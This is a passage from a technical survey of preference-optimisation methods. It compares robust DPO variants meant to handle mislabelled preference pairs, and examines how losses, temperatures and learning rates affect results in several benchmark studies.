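| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

When a fifth of the labels are wrong, every weight is raised to offset the wrong labels, which push the model in the wrong direction. Suppose the model favours the truly better answer in a pair by a margin of 3. There is an 80% chance that the label is correct and pushes the model towards that answer with a weight of 0.38, and a 20% chance that it is flipped and pushes the model away with a weight of 1.29. The average push towards the better answer is 0.05, the same as DPO would apply with a clean label.

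The three methods also settle at different preferences after training. If 90% of people prefer an answer and 20% of the labels then flip, only 74% of the recorded labels favour it. With many labels on the pair, DPO settles at a preference of 74%, rDPO recovers the original 90%, and cDPO settles at 64%. Smoothing therefore further weakens a preference that the flips have already weakened, although all three methods still rank the better answer first.

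These averages need many labels on the same or similar pairs. If a pair has only one label, rDPO's weight in this example never falls below 0.33, so the margin keeps growing and the loss has no minimum. Unlikelihood training has a similar but larger constant push, which ruined the model's text in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on rDPO's error for log-linear policies, in which only the last layer of the model changes. The bound is proportional to

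$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. By this measure, a flip rate of 20% costs as much as losing 64% of the data, and a flip rate of 40% costs as much as losing 96%. The proof assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice.

Dr. DPO instead uses distributionally robust optimisation to handle noise across the whole dataset. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) describes it as a hedge against worst-case noise that treats every comparison alike. Cho and colleagues compared Dr. DPO with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Its average win rate was 50.3%, almost the same as DPO's.

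### Less weight on contradicted labels

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, lowers a pair's weight when the model strongly contradicts its label. The loss combines DPO's with a second term:

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[-\log\sigma(m)+\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The second term uses $\sigma$ without a logarithm, as KTO does, so its gradient weight is highest at a margin of zero and falls on either side. With $\alpha=14$, the value used in the main experiments, the combined weight is 0.39 at a margin of −3, 1.00 at 0 and 0.17 at +3. The combined weight stays above 0.25 however badly the model ranks a pair.

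Liang and colleagues prove that randomly flipping fewer than half the labels doesn't change the minimum of the second term. But minimising that term alone would drive the model's preference for any majority answer to 100%, even if only three of four annotators preferred it. They keep some of the DPO loss partly because it preserves differences of opinion.

Partway through training, ROPO also removes the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. For each removed pair, the model writes new answers to the prompt. ROPO pairs these with the original answers, labels the new answers as worse, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss.

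An ablation on Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback added these components one at a time. The table gives win rates on the original AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new answers | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

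Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component, but when 40% of the labels were flipped, the loss added 3.7 points and filtering added 1.7. On unflipped data, the loss alone did slightly worse than DPO, but the DPO figure comes from a model that other developers had released.

On the Reddit summaries, ROPO's win rate with Mistral was 79.0% when no extra labels were flipped, against 63.0% for DPO. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to noise already in the data. It could also come from the new pairs, which train the model to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own, because the evaluation compares the model's summaries with the dataset's.

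### A flip probability for each pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than others, for example when both answers are long. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon_i$ in a method called flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). With $p=\sigma(m)$, the loss is the negative log of the probability of seeing the recorded label:

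$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p+\varepsilon_i\,(1-p)\big].$$

The gradient weight is DPO's weight multiplied by a factor that depends on both the flip probability and the model's own prediction:

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p+\varepsilon_i}\,(1-p).$$

| Flip probability | Weight at −3 | Weight at 0 | Weight at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
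| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.30 | −0.12 |

At a flip probability of 0.2, FA-DPO gives the misranked pair a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.75 for cDPO and 1.29 for rDPO. All three methods start from the same assumption about errors, but only FA-DPO counts strong disagreement between the model and a label as evidence that the label was flipped. When the flip probability is above 0.5, FA-DPO's update reverses and favours the answer labelled "rejected".

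FA-DPO estimates $\varepsilon_i$ by logistic regression on the answers' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. Each feature enters as an average over the two answers and an absolute difference, so swapping the labels changes neither value. The regression can therefore learn that labels on long answers are unreliable, but it can't identify which of those labels are wrong. Training starts with a warm-up that fits the regression, then alternates between the regression and the policy.

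Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped. Mistral 7B trained with FA-DPO had a win rate of 59.0% against its starting model, compared with 45.0% for SimPO, the best of the other methods, and 35.4% for DPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates were 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with DPO.

The test suited FA-DPO because another logistic model of the same features determined which labels were flipped. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features, but the errors still followed a pattern that it could partly learn. If labels are flipped at random, the features don't help predict which ones are wrong, and FA-DPO can do no better than use one flip probability for all pairs.

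With Pythia 1B, FA-DPO's win rate was 66.9% without added flips and 69.8% with 40% of labels flipped. The rise may be due to a difference in the data, since only the run without flips included pairs with small score gaps. The wrong labels themselves are unlikely to have helped.

### Learning the weights

Instead of choosing a formula for the weights, a developer can train a second model to set them. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, first work out what ideal weights would do. Let $q$ be the share of recorded labels that favour answer A over answer B. Give labels for A a weight of $g_A$ and labels for B a weight of $g_B$. Weighted DPO then settles at a margin of

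$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g_A}{g_B}.$$

In the earlier example, flipped labels reduced a 90% preference to 74%. To restore the 90%, labels for the preferred answer need about 3.2 times the weight of labels for the other answer. Qu and colleagues prove that weights chosen to minimise the loss on clean data would have the right ratio. Their proof assumes that each pair's weight can take any positive value, which a real weighting model can only approximate.

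The usual method, meta-learning, trains the policy with one set of weights on the preference pairs, checks it on a small set of trusted labels, and adjusts the weights to improve performance on those labels. Qu and colleagues describe two earlier versions for preference data. MetaPO bases its weights on how a pair's margin changes during training, how much the margin fluctuates, and how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The other combines measures of consistency, learning difficulty, and the model's confidence in its text.

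Qu and colleagues do without trusted labels by checking whether the policy is consistent. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, keep the two answers unchanged, and favour weights that lead the policy to make the same prediction for both versions of the prompt. A small network sets the weights from the implicit margin and the sum of the two implicit rewards. They report better alignment than several DPO baselines, with larger gains at medium and high flip rates. However, rewording the prompt will not reveal errors that the policy makes consistently, such as a preference for long answers learned from biased labels.

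### Clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, considers three possibilities for each pair: the label is right, it is reversed, or the answers are too close to call. It subtracts a running average from the pair's implicit margin and divides the result by a running standard deviation. The standardised margin $z$ then determines three weights that add up to 1. A high $z$ favours "clean", a low $z$ favours "flipped", and a $z$ near zero favours "tied". The loss is

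$$-q_{\text{clean}}\log\sigma(m)-q_{\text{flip}}\log\sigma(-m)+q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big).$$

The last term pulls the margin towards zero. All three weights are constants in the gradient step. The first 7% of training steps use plain DPO. Later steps mix in this loss, more heavily for pairs where one possibility dominates.

Because the average is subtracted, a pair can count as evidence of a flip even when the model agrees with the label. For example, if the average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a $z$ of −0.5. In one test on Qwen2.5 7B, Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of labels, but "flipped" was the most likely state for 26% of pairs.

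The evidence on how well PLC-DPO finds errors is mixed. Cho and colleagues measured the probability that a flipped pair gets a higher $q_{\text{flip}}$ than an unflipped one, where guessing would give 0.50. With 20% of labels flipped, the probability was 0.73 in one test. In the test on Qwen2.5 7B, which flipped labels on hard pairs, it was 0.29 at a flip rate of 5%, 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. The low figures may arise because, when the model's ranking of a pair contradicts the original label, the flipped label matches that ranking and so looks correct.

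The tie weight was higher for more ambiguous pairs, as it should be, but only slightly. On MultiPref, it averaged 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs on which annotators disagreed and 0.100 for pairs on which they mostly chose a tie. In another test, replacing 30% of UltraFeedback with pairs of equal score raised PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data from 58.3% to 68.5%.

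Across the 57 combinations, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO. Most of these win rates come from one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a sample of Qwen2.5 7B's answers, the win rates were lower, at 56.8% instead of 61.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 61.3% instead of 76.9% on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna test. Cho and colleagues also list a baseline called rDPO, but they cite the R-DPO paper on length correction for it, so its scores may not measure Chowdhury and colleagues' method.

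An ablation on Qwen2.5 1.5B suggests that reversing labels helps. The full method averaged a win rate of 59.0% against DPO on four benchmarks. The rate fell to 51.6% without the flipped state and to 57.6% without the tied state. Lowering the weight of doubtful pairs without reversing any gave 53.4%.

### A reliability weight from 1 to 0

Luo and colleagues propose reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), which gives each label a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The loss on a pair is

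$$-\log\big[w\,p+(1-w)(1-p)\big]+P(w).$$

The first term is FA-DPO's loss with $w=1-\varepsilon_i$. At $w=1$ the label is assumed correct, and the pair trains as in DPO. At $w=\tfrac12$ the pair has no effect, because the term no longer depends on the policy. At $w=0$ the pair trains as in DPO with its labels swapped.

FA-DPO predicts $\varepsilon_i$ from features of the pair, whereas RW-DPO fits a separate $w$ to every label. Without the penalty $P(w)$, the best $w$ would be 0 whenever the model gave the label less than a 50% chance, so training would reverse every label that the model contradicted. The penalty makes distrust costly. With $u=-\log w$, it is

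$$P(w)=\begin{cases}\lambda u-\dfrac{u^2}{2a}&\text{if }u\le a\lambda,\\[6pt]\dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constants $\lambda$ and $a$ set the penalty's strength and shape. Its slope at $w=1$ keeps mildly contradicted labels at full trust. The penalty then levels off, so fully reversing a label incurs a finite penalty and can be worthwhile when the contradiction is strong enough.

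Margins grow during training, so RW-DPO divides them by a robust estimate of their standard deviation before calculating $w$. Unlike PLC-DPO, it does not subtract the average, and a label that the model agrees with always keeps a weight of 1. In the language-model experiments, $w$ falls below 1 only when the scaled margin is below −0.85. The table is calculated from the update rule with those settings, for margins with a standard deviation of 1.

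| Implicit margin | Reliability weight | DPO gradient weight | RW-DPO gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At these settings, $w$ cannot fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reverses a label. In practice it almost ignores pairs whose labels the policy strongly contradicts and treats the rest as DPO does, which makes it close to a filter that changes with the policy. It also almost ignores a strongly contradicted pair when the label is correct, as it may be on a hard maths problem.

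The method also depends on starting from a model that is mostly right. Swapping every label and replacing every $w$ with $1-w$ leaves the first term of the loss unchanged, so by that term alone the data would fit equally well if nearly all the labels were wrong. The penalty favours solutions that trust most of the labels, and an initial period of plain DPO starts the model near such a solution.

### What one label can reveal

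Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can detect flips from one label per pair. Suppose a method knows the true margin $d$ between two answers, and the label is equally likely to be clean or flipped. A clean label favours the better answer with probability $\sigma(|d|)$, and a flipped label does so with probability $\sigma(-|d|)$. The best rule is to call a label flipped when it favours the worse answer. That rule is wrong with probability

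$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

The error rate is 50% for a tie, 27% at a margin of 1, 5% at a margin of 3 and 1% at a margin of 4.6. Every label in a large dataset can be classified correctly only if every margin is at least about the natural logarithm of the number of pairs, which is 11 for 60,000 pairs.

Most datasets have fewer flips than the proof assumes, which makes it harder to tell a flip from a minority opinion. With a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 1, only 23% of the labels that favour the worse answer are flips. The rest are genuine minority opinions, which the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Flips become the more likely explanation only above a margin of 2.2. Flips on near ties are undetectable, but they also do the least harm because labels on those pairs are almost random anyway.

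In practice, a method has only the policy's estimate of the margin, which the policy learned partly from wrong labels. To see what is possible under better conditions, Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which the true rewards were a linear function of known features. When flips occurred only on pairs with true margins of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped pairs, and 91% of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO flagged 99%, but only 35% of its flags were correct.

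With random flips in the same simulations, no robust method recovered the direction of the true preferences much better than DPO. The flips mainly made DPO's margins too small. RW-DPO had a lower average relative error than DPO (0.38 against 0.63), but this measure includes errors in scale. Random flips may therefore distort the strength of a model's preferences more than its rankings, at least when the model has the right form and enough data.

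### A test with up to 30% flipped labels

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, flipping none, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They used Skywork-Reward-V2 to compare each model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. The table gives win rates after two passes through the data, averaged over three seeds.

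| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both scored higher than DPO trained on clean labels at every flip rate. The difference between them at a 30% flip rate is well within the variation across seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points for RW-DPO. rDPO recovered part of the performance that DPO lost. cDPO did worse than DPO, which might be expected because it further weakens preferences that are already diluted.

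Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check which pairs each method corrected. For RW-DPO, they measured the reduction in each pair's reliability, $1-w$, and for PLC-DPO, the weight that the loss put on the reversed label.

| Share of the total correction on flipped pairs | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| PLC-DPO | 10% | 20% | 30% |
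| RW-DPO | 26% | 43% | 51% |

PLC-DPO was no better than chance at choosing flipped pairs to correct, yet its win rates matched RW-DPO's. However, the figures for how well RW-DPO found flipped pairs use its weights from the second pass through the data, while Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's weights from the final model. By then the model might have learned some of the wrong labels, so PLC-DPO could have found more flips earlier in training.

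RW-DPO's corrections were better targeted, but it still missed most of the flipped labels. It flagged about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the clean labels.

### Finding errors or changing the training

A method that found and corrected every flipped label would train on the original data, making it identical to clean-label DPO, with a win rate of 50%. Both methods scored higher, so at least part of their gain comes from something other than correcting labels.

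RW-DPO's own flags support the same conclusion. At a flip rate of 30%, about 26% of the labels it left at full weight were still wrong. Judging by the DPO row in the table, plain DPO with that many wrong labels would have a win rate of about 38%, far below RW-DPO's 55.1%. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the flags, because DPO gives the flagged pairs the most weight.

The extra gain could come from correcting errors already in UltraFeedback. Cho and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's flip weights predicted which of its labels conflicted with the Skywork reward model, scoring 0.78 on the same scale, where guessing gives 0.50. Both papers also used Skywork to measure win rates, so moving the labels towards Skywork's rankings should help. But such corrections may not help much, since in Gao and colleagues' experiment, reversing the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with another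 reward model raised DPO's win rates by less than 1 point.

Milder training is another possible explanation. RW-DPO nearly ignores the pairs that DPO weights most heavily, which might prevent overfitting whether or not the labels are wrong. But the other results do not suggest that DPO was training too hard. cDPO, which is milder than DPO, did worse, and rDPO, which has larger weights, did better. A second pass through the data also raised DPO's win rate at every flip rate, from 37.8% to 50.0% with no labels flipped and from 26.4% to 34.5% with 30% flipped.

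After one pass, DPO, cDPO and rDPO had almost equal average win rates on flipped data (30.0%, 29.3% and 30.4%). This would be expected if margins were still small, because the three losses then differ mostly by a constant factor, which the Adam optimiser largely cancels. The win rates separated in the second pass, when rDPO kept raising the margins of pairs the model had already learned and cDPO began to limit them. In this experiment, the model seems to have benefited from moving further from its starting point.

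RW-DPO and PLC-DPO may help the model move further in the direction that most pairs favour. Pairs that contradict the model normally slow this movement, but not if they are ignored or reversed. Luo and colleagues note that lowering the weights of these pairs makes the margins grow. If most chosen answers are more detailed than the rejected ones, for example, the model would give more detailed answers to every prompt. A reward model may score these answers highly even when the pairs that favoured less detail were correctly labelled.

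The models' rankings fit this explanation better than they fit error correction. At a flip rate of 30%, RW-DPO ranked 61.2% of clean test pairs correctly and PLC-DPO 61.0%, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for cDPO. Removing errors should have improved these rankings, or at least not made them worse.

PLC-DPO also had a large lead on a dataset where probably few labels were wrong. HH-Golden replaces the chosen answers in HH-RLHF with better ones, and Xu and colleagues found that plain DPO ranked 98.9% of its test pairs correctly. After training on this data, PLC-DPO won 74.3% of comparisons with DPO, while ROPO won 39.0%. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO was level with DPO on the original labels and won about 70% of comparisons when both methods trained with 30% of the labels flipped. PLC-DPO clearly protects against flipped labels on these datasets, but the comparison doesn't show whether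 it does so by identifying them.

Two controls would help to separate the explanations. The first is to tune DPO's learning rate and temperature until the policy moves as far from the reference model as it does under RW-DPO. The second is to shuffle RW-DPO's weights among pairs with similar margins, which would keep the change in training but remove any information the weights carry about wrong labels beyond what the margins provide.

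## How the methods compare under the same conditions

Most of the gains reported for weighting methods come from the papers that proposed them, each with its own data, settings and judge. Even plain DPO scores very differently from paper to paper. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 19.5% in the MixDPO paper, 28.2% in the WPO paper (with stored data), 40.3% in the AMaPO paper, 43.7% in the Uni-DPO paper and 48.2% in the FocalPO paper. Different judges and training answers probably explain much of this range, which is far wider than the gains over DPO that most of these papers report. A few studies have held more of the conditions fixed.

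### Twenty losses on one task

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) describes OXRL, a framework in which 51 training methods share all their code except the loss. The largest experiment trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 other losses, using five random seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own solutions to the training problems in GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The score was the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that the trained model answered correctly. A program checks the answers, so the score does not depend on a judge's opinion.

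The table covers DPO and ten of the other losses. The last column is a 95% interval for the difference from DPO, calculated from the published means and standard deviations without correcting for the number of tests.

| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | +1.3 to +6.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | +3.9 | +0.8 to +6.9 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | −0.2 to +5.4 |
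| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | +2.4 | −0.5 to +5.3 |
| cDPO | 50.7 | +1.0 | −2.1 to +4.0 |
| KTO | 50.5 | +0.7 | −2.5 to +3.9 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | +0.1 | −3.3 to +3.5 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – | – |
| FocalPO | 47.0 | −2.7 | −6.9 to +1.5 |
| β-DPO | 45.8 | −4.0 | −9.3 to +1.3 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 |

With 19 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, about one would come out significant by chance. Li therefore required a p-value below 0.0026. By that standard, no loss did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse. Li concluded that developers can safely use plain DPO, and estimated the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, compared with about 50 points for model size.

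### What five seeds can detect

The experiment could not have detected a gain of the size that most weighting papers report. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds. If another loss varies as much, the standard error of the difference between two five-seed averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.27^2}{5}+\frac{2.27^2}{5}}\approx1.44.$$

With so few runs, a p-value below 0.0026 requires a difference of about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points. If a loss were truly 1 point better than DPO, the test would detect the gain about 1% of the time. An 80% chance of detection would require a true gain of about 8 points. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain, which does not fit the published spread.

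The comparison therefore did not find differences between the losses, but this does not show that they perform equally well. The intervals for ORPO and DPO-Positive exclude zero and extend to almost 7 points. For FocalPO and β-DPO, the data are compatible with a small gain or a substantial loss, but they make a large gain from either method unlikely on this task.

The spread between seeds is hard to interpret. Li discovered after the main runs that the framework had not passed its seeds to the component that shuffles the data, so every run saw the pairs in the same order. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was exactly the same for all five seeds. Identical models should get identical test scores, because the test always uses the model's most likely token, yet the published results show a spread for every loss, and its source is unclear.

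Li then fixed the fault and retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO averaged 49.1% and IPO 52.2%, and every IPO run beat every DPO run. This is some evidence that the choice of loss can change the result by more than 1 point. But both methods set the regularisation constant to 0.1, which restrains the policy to different degrees in the two losses, so tuning might close the gap.

### Default settings and clean labels

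Li used each method's published defaults instead of tuning it, reasoning that practitioners usually do the same. However, the settings listed for SimPO are not its usual ones. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, a pair reaches its target only when the average log-probability per token is 5 higher for the chosen answer, which makes a typical chosen token about 150 times as probable as a typical rejected one. Meng and colleagues' recommended values put the target between 0.2 and 0.75. At Li's settings, nearly every pair keeps a weight of about 0.6 throughout training, so SimPO loses the decline in weight that keeps DPO from pushing too hard on pairs it has already learned. The experiment's one significant result may therefore be due to these settings.

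The two difficulty-based methods may also have had an unfair test. β-DPO sets its temperature from the average margin of a batch, but OXRL processes one prompt at a time and adds up the gradients over eight. If the code computes the average separately for each prompt, it runs the per-pair version of β-DPO, which did worse than plain DPO in β-DPO's own paper. Li reports that β-DPO's training was extremely unstable. Li describes FocalPO only as a focal loss, so the code could favour either misranked or correctly ranked pairs. At its published setting, FocalPO barely changes DPO's weights near a margin of zero, so a fall of 2.7 points is more likely to come from noise or a different implementation than from the published weights.

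The task also affects the comparison, because maths problems have checkable answers and their labels probably contain few of the mistakes, ties and differences of taste that cDPO and similar methods are meant to handle. cDPO scored within a point of DPO, but this is weak evidence of how it would do on noisy human labels. In Luo and colleagues' test with flipped labels, the robust losses' scores differed clearly.

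Three of the five best losses in OXRL (ORPO, DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO) include a term that helps keep the chosen answer's own probability high. Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's reference solutions did better still, at 54.4% in the rerun. Imitating good solutions may help more on this task than contrasting them with bad ones. Li saw no pattern among the families of losses, and the apparent advantage of supporting the chosen answer was noticed only after the results were known, so it needs a separate test.

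Li also compared a smaller set of methods at other sizes and found that SimPO rose from last place at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion. Much of that rise depends on how answers are scored. Under strict scoring, which accepts only the expected format, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% with SimPO and 83.9% with DPO. When the scoring program accepted other formats, DPO led with 85.0% and SimPO came fourth of five with 81.0%. On MATH, a harder set of problems that the models had not trained on, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of each other, which is less than the sampling error of a single score on its 5,000 problems.

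### Eight losses with their own tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses and searched for the best settings of each, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. The main ones trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback after a common stage of supervised fine-tuning.

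Once tuned, the losses fell into two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning they depend on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning they push each answer's score towards its own level regardless of the other's. On Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored between 19.0% and 21.5% with the pairwise losses and between 13.5% and 17.3% with the pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, all four pairwise losses would outscore all four pointwise ones by chance once in 70 times. The losses split the same way on Mistral.

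The most direct comparison is between ORPO, which scored 20.9%, and ASFT, a pointwise loss based on the same odds of each answer, which scored 13.5%. The pairwise methods differed little from one another. DPO scored 19.0% and SimPO, the best of them, scored 21.5%, with confidence intervals of nearly 2 points on either side.

The split did not appear everywhere. On summaries of Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%, and on UltraFeedback the 3-billion-parameter model gave mixed results. In mathematics, where the researchers used checkable answers, the two groups of losses performed similarly at 7 billion parameters but differed at 14 billion. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting the scores of both answers to a prompt. The model has capacity to spare on a very easy task, and both kinds of loss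 do poorly on a very hard one, so the waste would affect results only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

None of the eight losses weights pairs by a judge's confidence or a separate measure of difficulty, so the study does not test those schemes directly. IPO's gradient puts far more weight than DPO's on badly misranked pairs, yet after tuning the two scored 19.1% and 19.0%. Very different gradient weightings can therefore produce models of about the same quality, at least when the temperature can be tuned.

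The best temperatures help to explain why. For DPO on UltraFeedback, they were 0.003 for the larger Llama, 0.005 for Mistral and 0.01 for the smaller Llama. In mathematics they were 0.05 and 0.1. At $\beta=0.003$, a shift of 100 in the right direction in the difference between two answers' log-probabilities lowers the pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.43, so DPO treats most pairs almost equally. A scheme that evens out DPO's weights may therefore look useful compared with a baseline at $\beta=0.1$ but add little to one at $\beta=0.003$.

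Other changes to the training recipe had effects as large as any new loss. Adding a temperature to ASFT raised its win rate on the Reddit summaries by 43.4 points. Removing ORPO's built-in fine-tuning term after a separate fine-tuning stage raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.4% to 24.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. DPO scored 23.4% in that comparison, far above the original ORPO but slightly below the modified version.

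### How much two settings can change

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the DPO loss fixed and varied only the learning rate and temperature. They trained five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a recent preference dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, and scored them on four chat benchmarks and seven tests with fixed answers.

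For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a difference in rating corresponds to a chance of winning. At that distance, the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The whole gain from DPO over supervised fine-tuning was 176 points, or a 73.3% chance of winning. Some settings made the model worse than it was before preference training. Each setting had only one training run, so chance widens the range, but differences between weighting schemes are usually much smaller than this range.

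Developers often choose settings by validation loss, the loss on held-out pairs. Mahadik and colleagues tested this practice with a measure called normalised regret, which is 0 for the best setting on a benchmark and 1 for the worst. Picking the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. For the smallest model, this method chose the worst setting. Across all model sizes, the rank correlation between low validation loss and good chat scores was only 0.18.

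Part of the problem is that $\beta$ changes the scale of the loss, so losses at different values of $\beta$ are not comparable. But when the researchers held $\beta$ fixed and varied only the learning rate, the correlation between the loss and the average score across all benchmarks still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

Several arguments for weighting rely on validation loss. Peng and colleagues used it as evidence of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues used it to measure how useful a pair is. Both findings may describe the loss correctly, but they are weak evidence that a weighting scheme will improve a model's answers, which has to be tested separately using win rates.

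Good settings also failed to transfer between datasets. Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine of the settings on UltraFeedback. At 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, the setting that was best on Dolci-Instruct-DPO was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. Filtering a dataset may also change which learning rate is best, so an experiment that uses the same settings for the filtered and full datasets can favour either one.

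The rankings of the nine settings on chat benchmarks also differed between small and large models. They agreed between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but every correlation between a small model and a large one was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13. OXRL's 20-way comparison used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whereas most of the weighting methods were developed on models with 7 billion or 8 billion.

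Tuning every baseline properly takes a lot of compute, but a short run for each setting is usually enough to rule out the bad ones. About 30% of the way through training, the ranking of settings on all benchmarks already had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking.

### AdaDPO on an equal grid

Papers that propose a method can also compare it fairly with the baseline. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with both DPO and their own method, using the same 16 combinations of learning rate and temperature for each.

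AdaDPO changes the balance between the two answers in a pair. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to an answer's probability $P$ contains a factor of $1/P$. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the chosen answer's gradient is a fifth the size of the rejected one's. AdaDPO offsets this by giving the two implicit rewards different temperatures. It compares how far the policy has raised each answer's probability per token relative to the reference model, and multiplies the chosen answer's temperature by the ratio, up to a limit of 2. The gradient step treats this multiplier as a constant, so on pairs that the policy is learning, the gradient with respect to log-probability is up to twice as large for the chosen answer as for the rejected one. It is debatable whether DPO needs this correction, because, as Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues acknowledge, its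 gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are already equal in size.

| Best result over 16 settings | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.01 | 8.03 |

AdaDPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 is about one standard error. DPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, but the confidence intervals mostly overlap (41.1 to 44.6 for DPO and 39.7 to 43.1 for AdaDPO). The researchers chose the best settings for both methods on the same benchmarks they report, so neither gained an advantage.

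Comparing the methods at all 16 settings is more informative than comparing their best scores. AdaDPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO at 13 settings, which is unlikely to be chance, although the runs are not independent because they share data and test prompts. It had a higher raw win rate at only 9 settings, and its answers were shorter at 12. AdaDPO seems to make answers somewhat more concise without making the judge much more likely to prefer them.

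A small change to the limit on the multiplier can also create or erase a lead of 2 points. With $\beta=0.01$, raising the limit from 2 to 2.5 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 44.2% to 40.5%. This drop is twice AdaDPO's lead over DPO, although Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues describe performance as robust over this range.

### How judges, length and tuning produce gains

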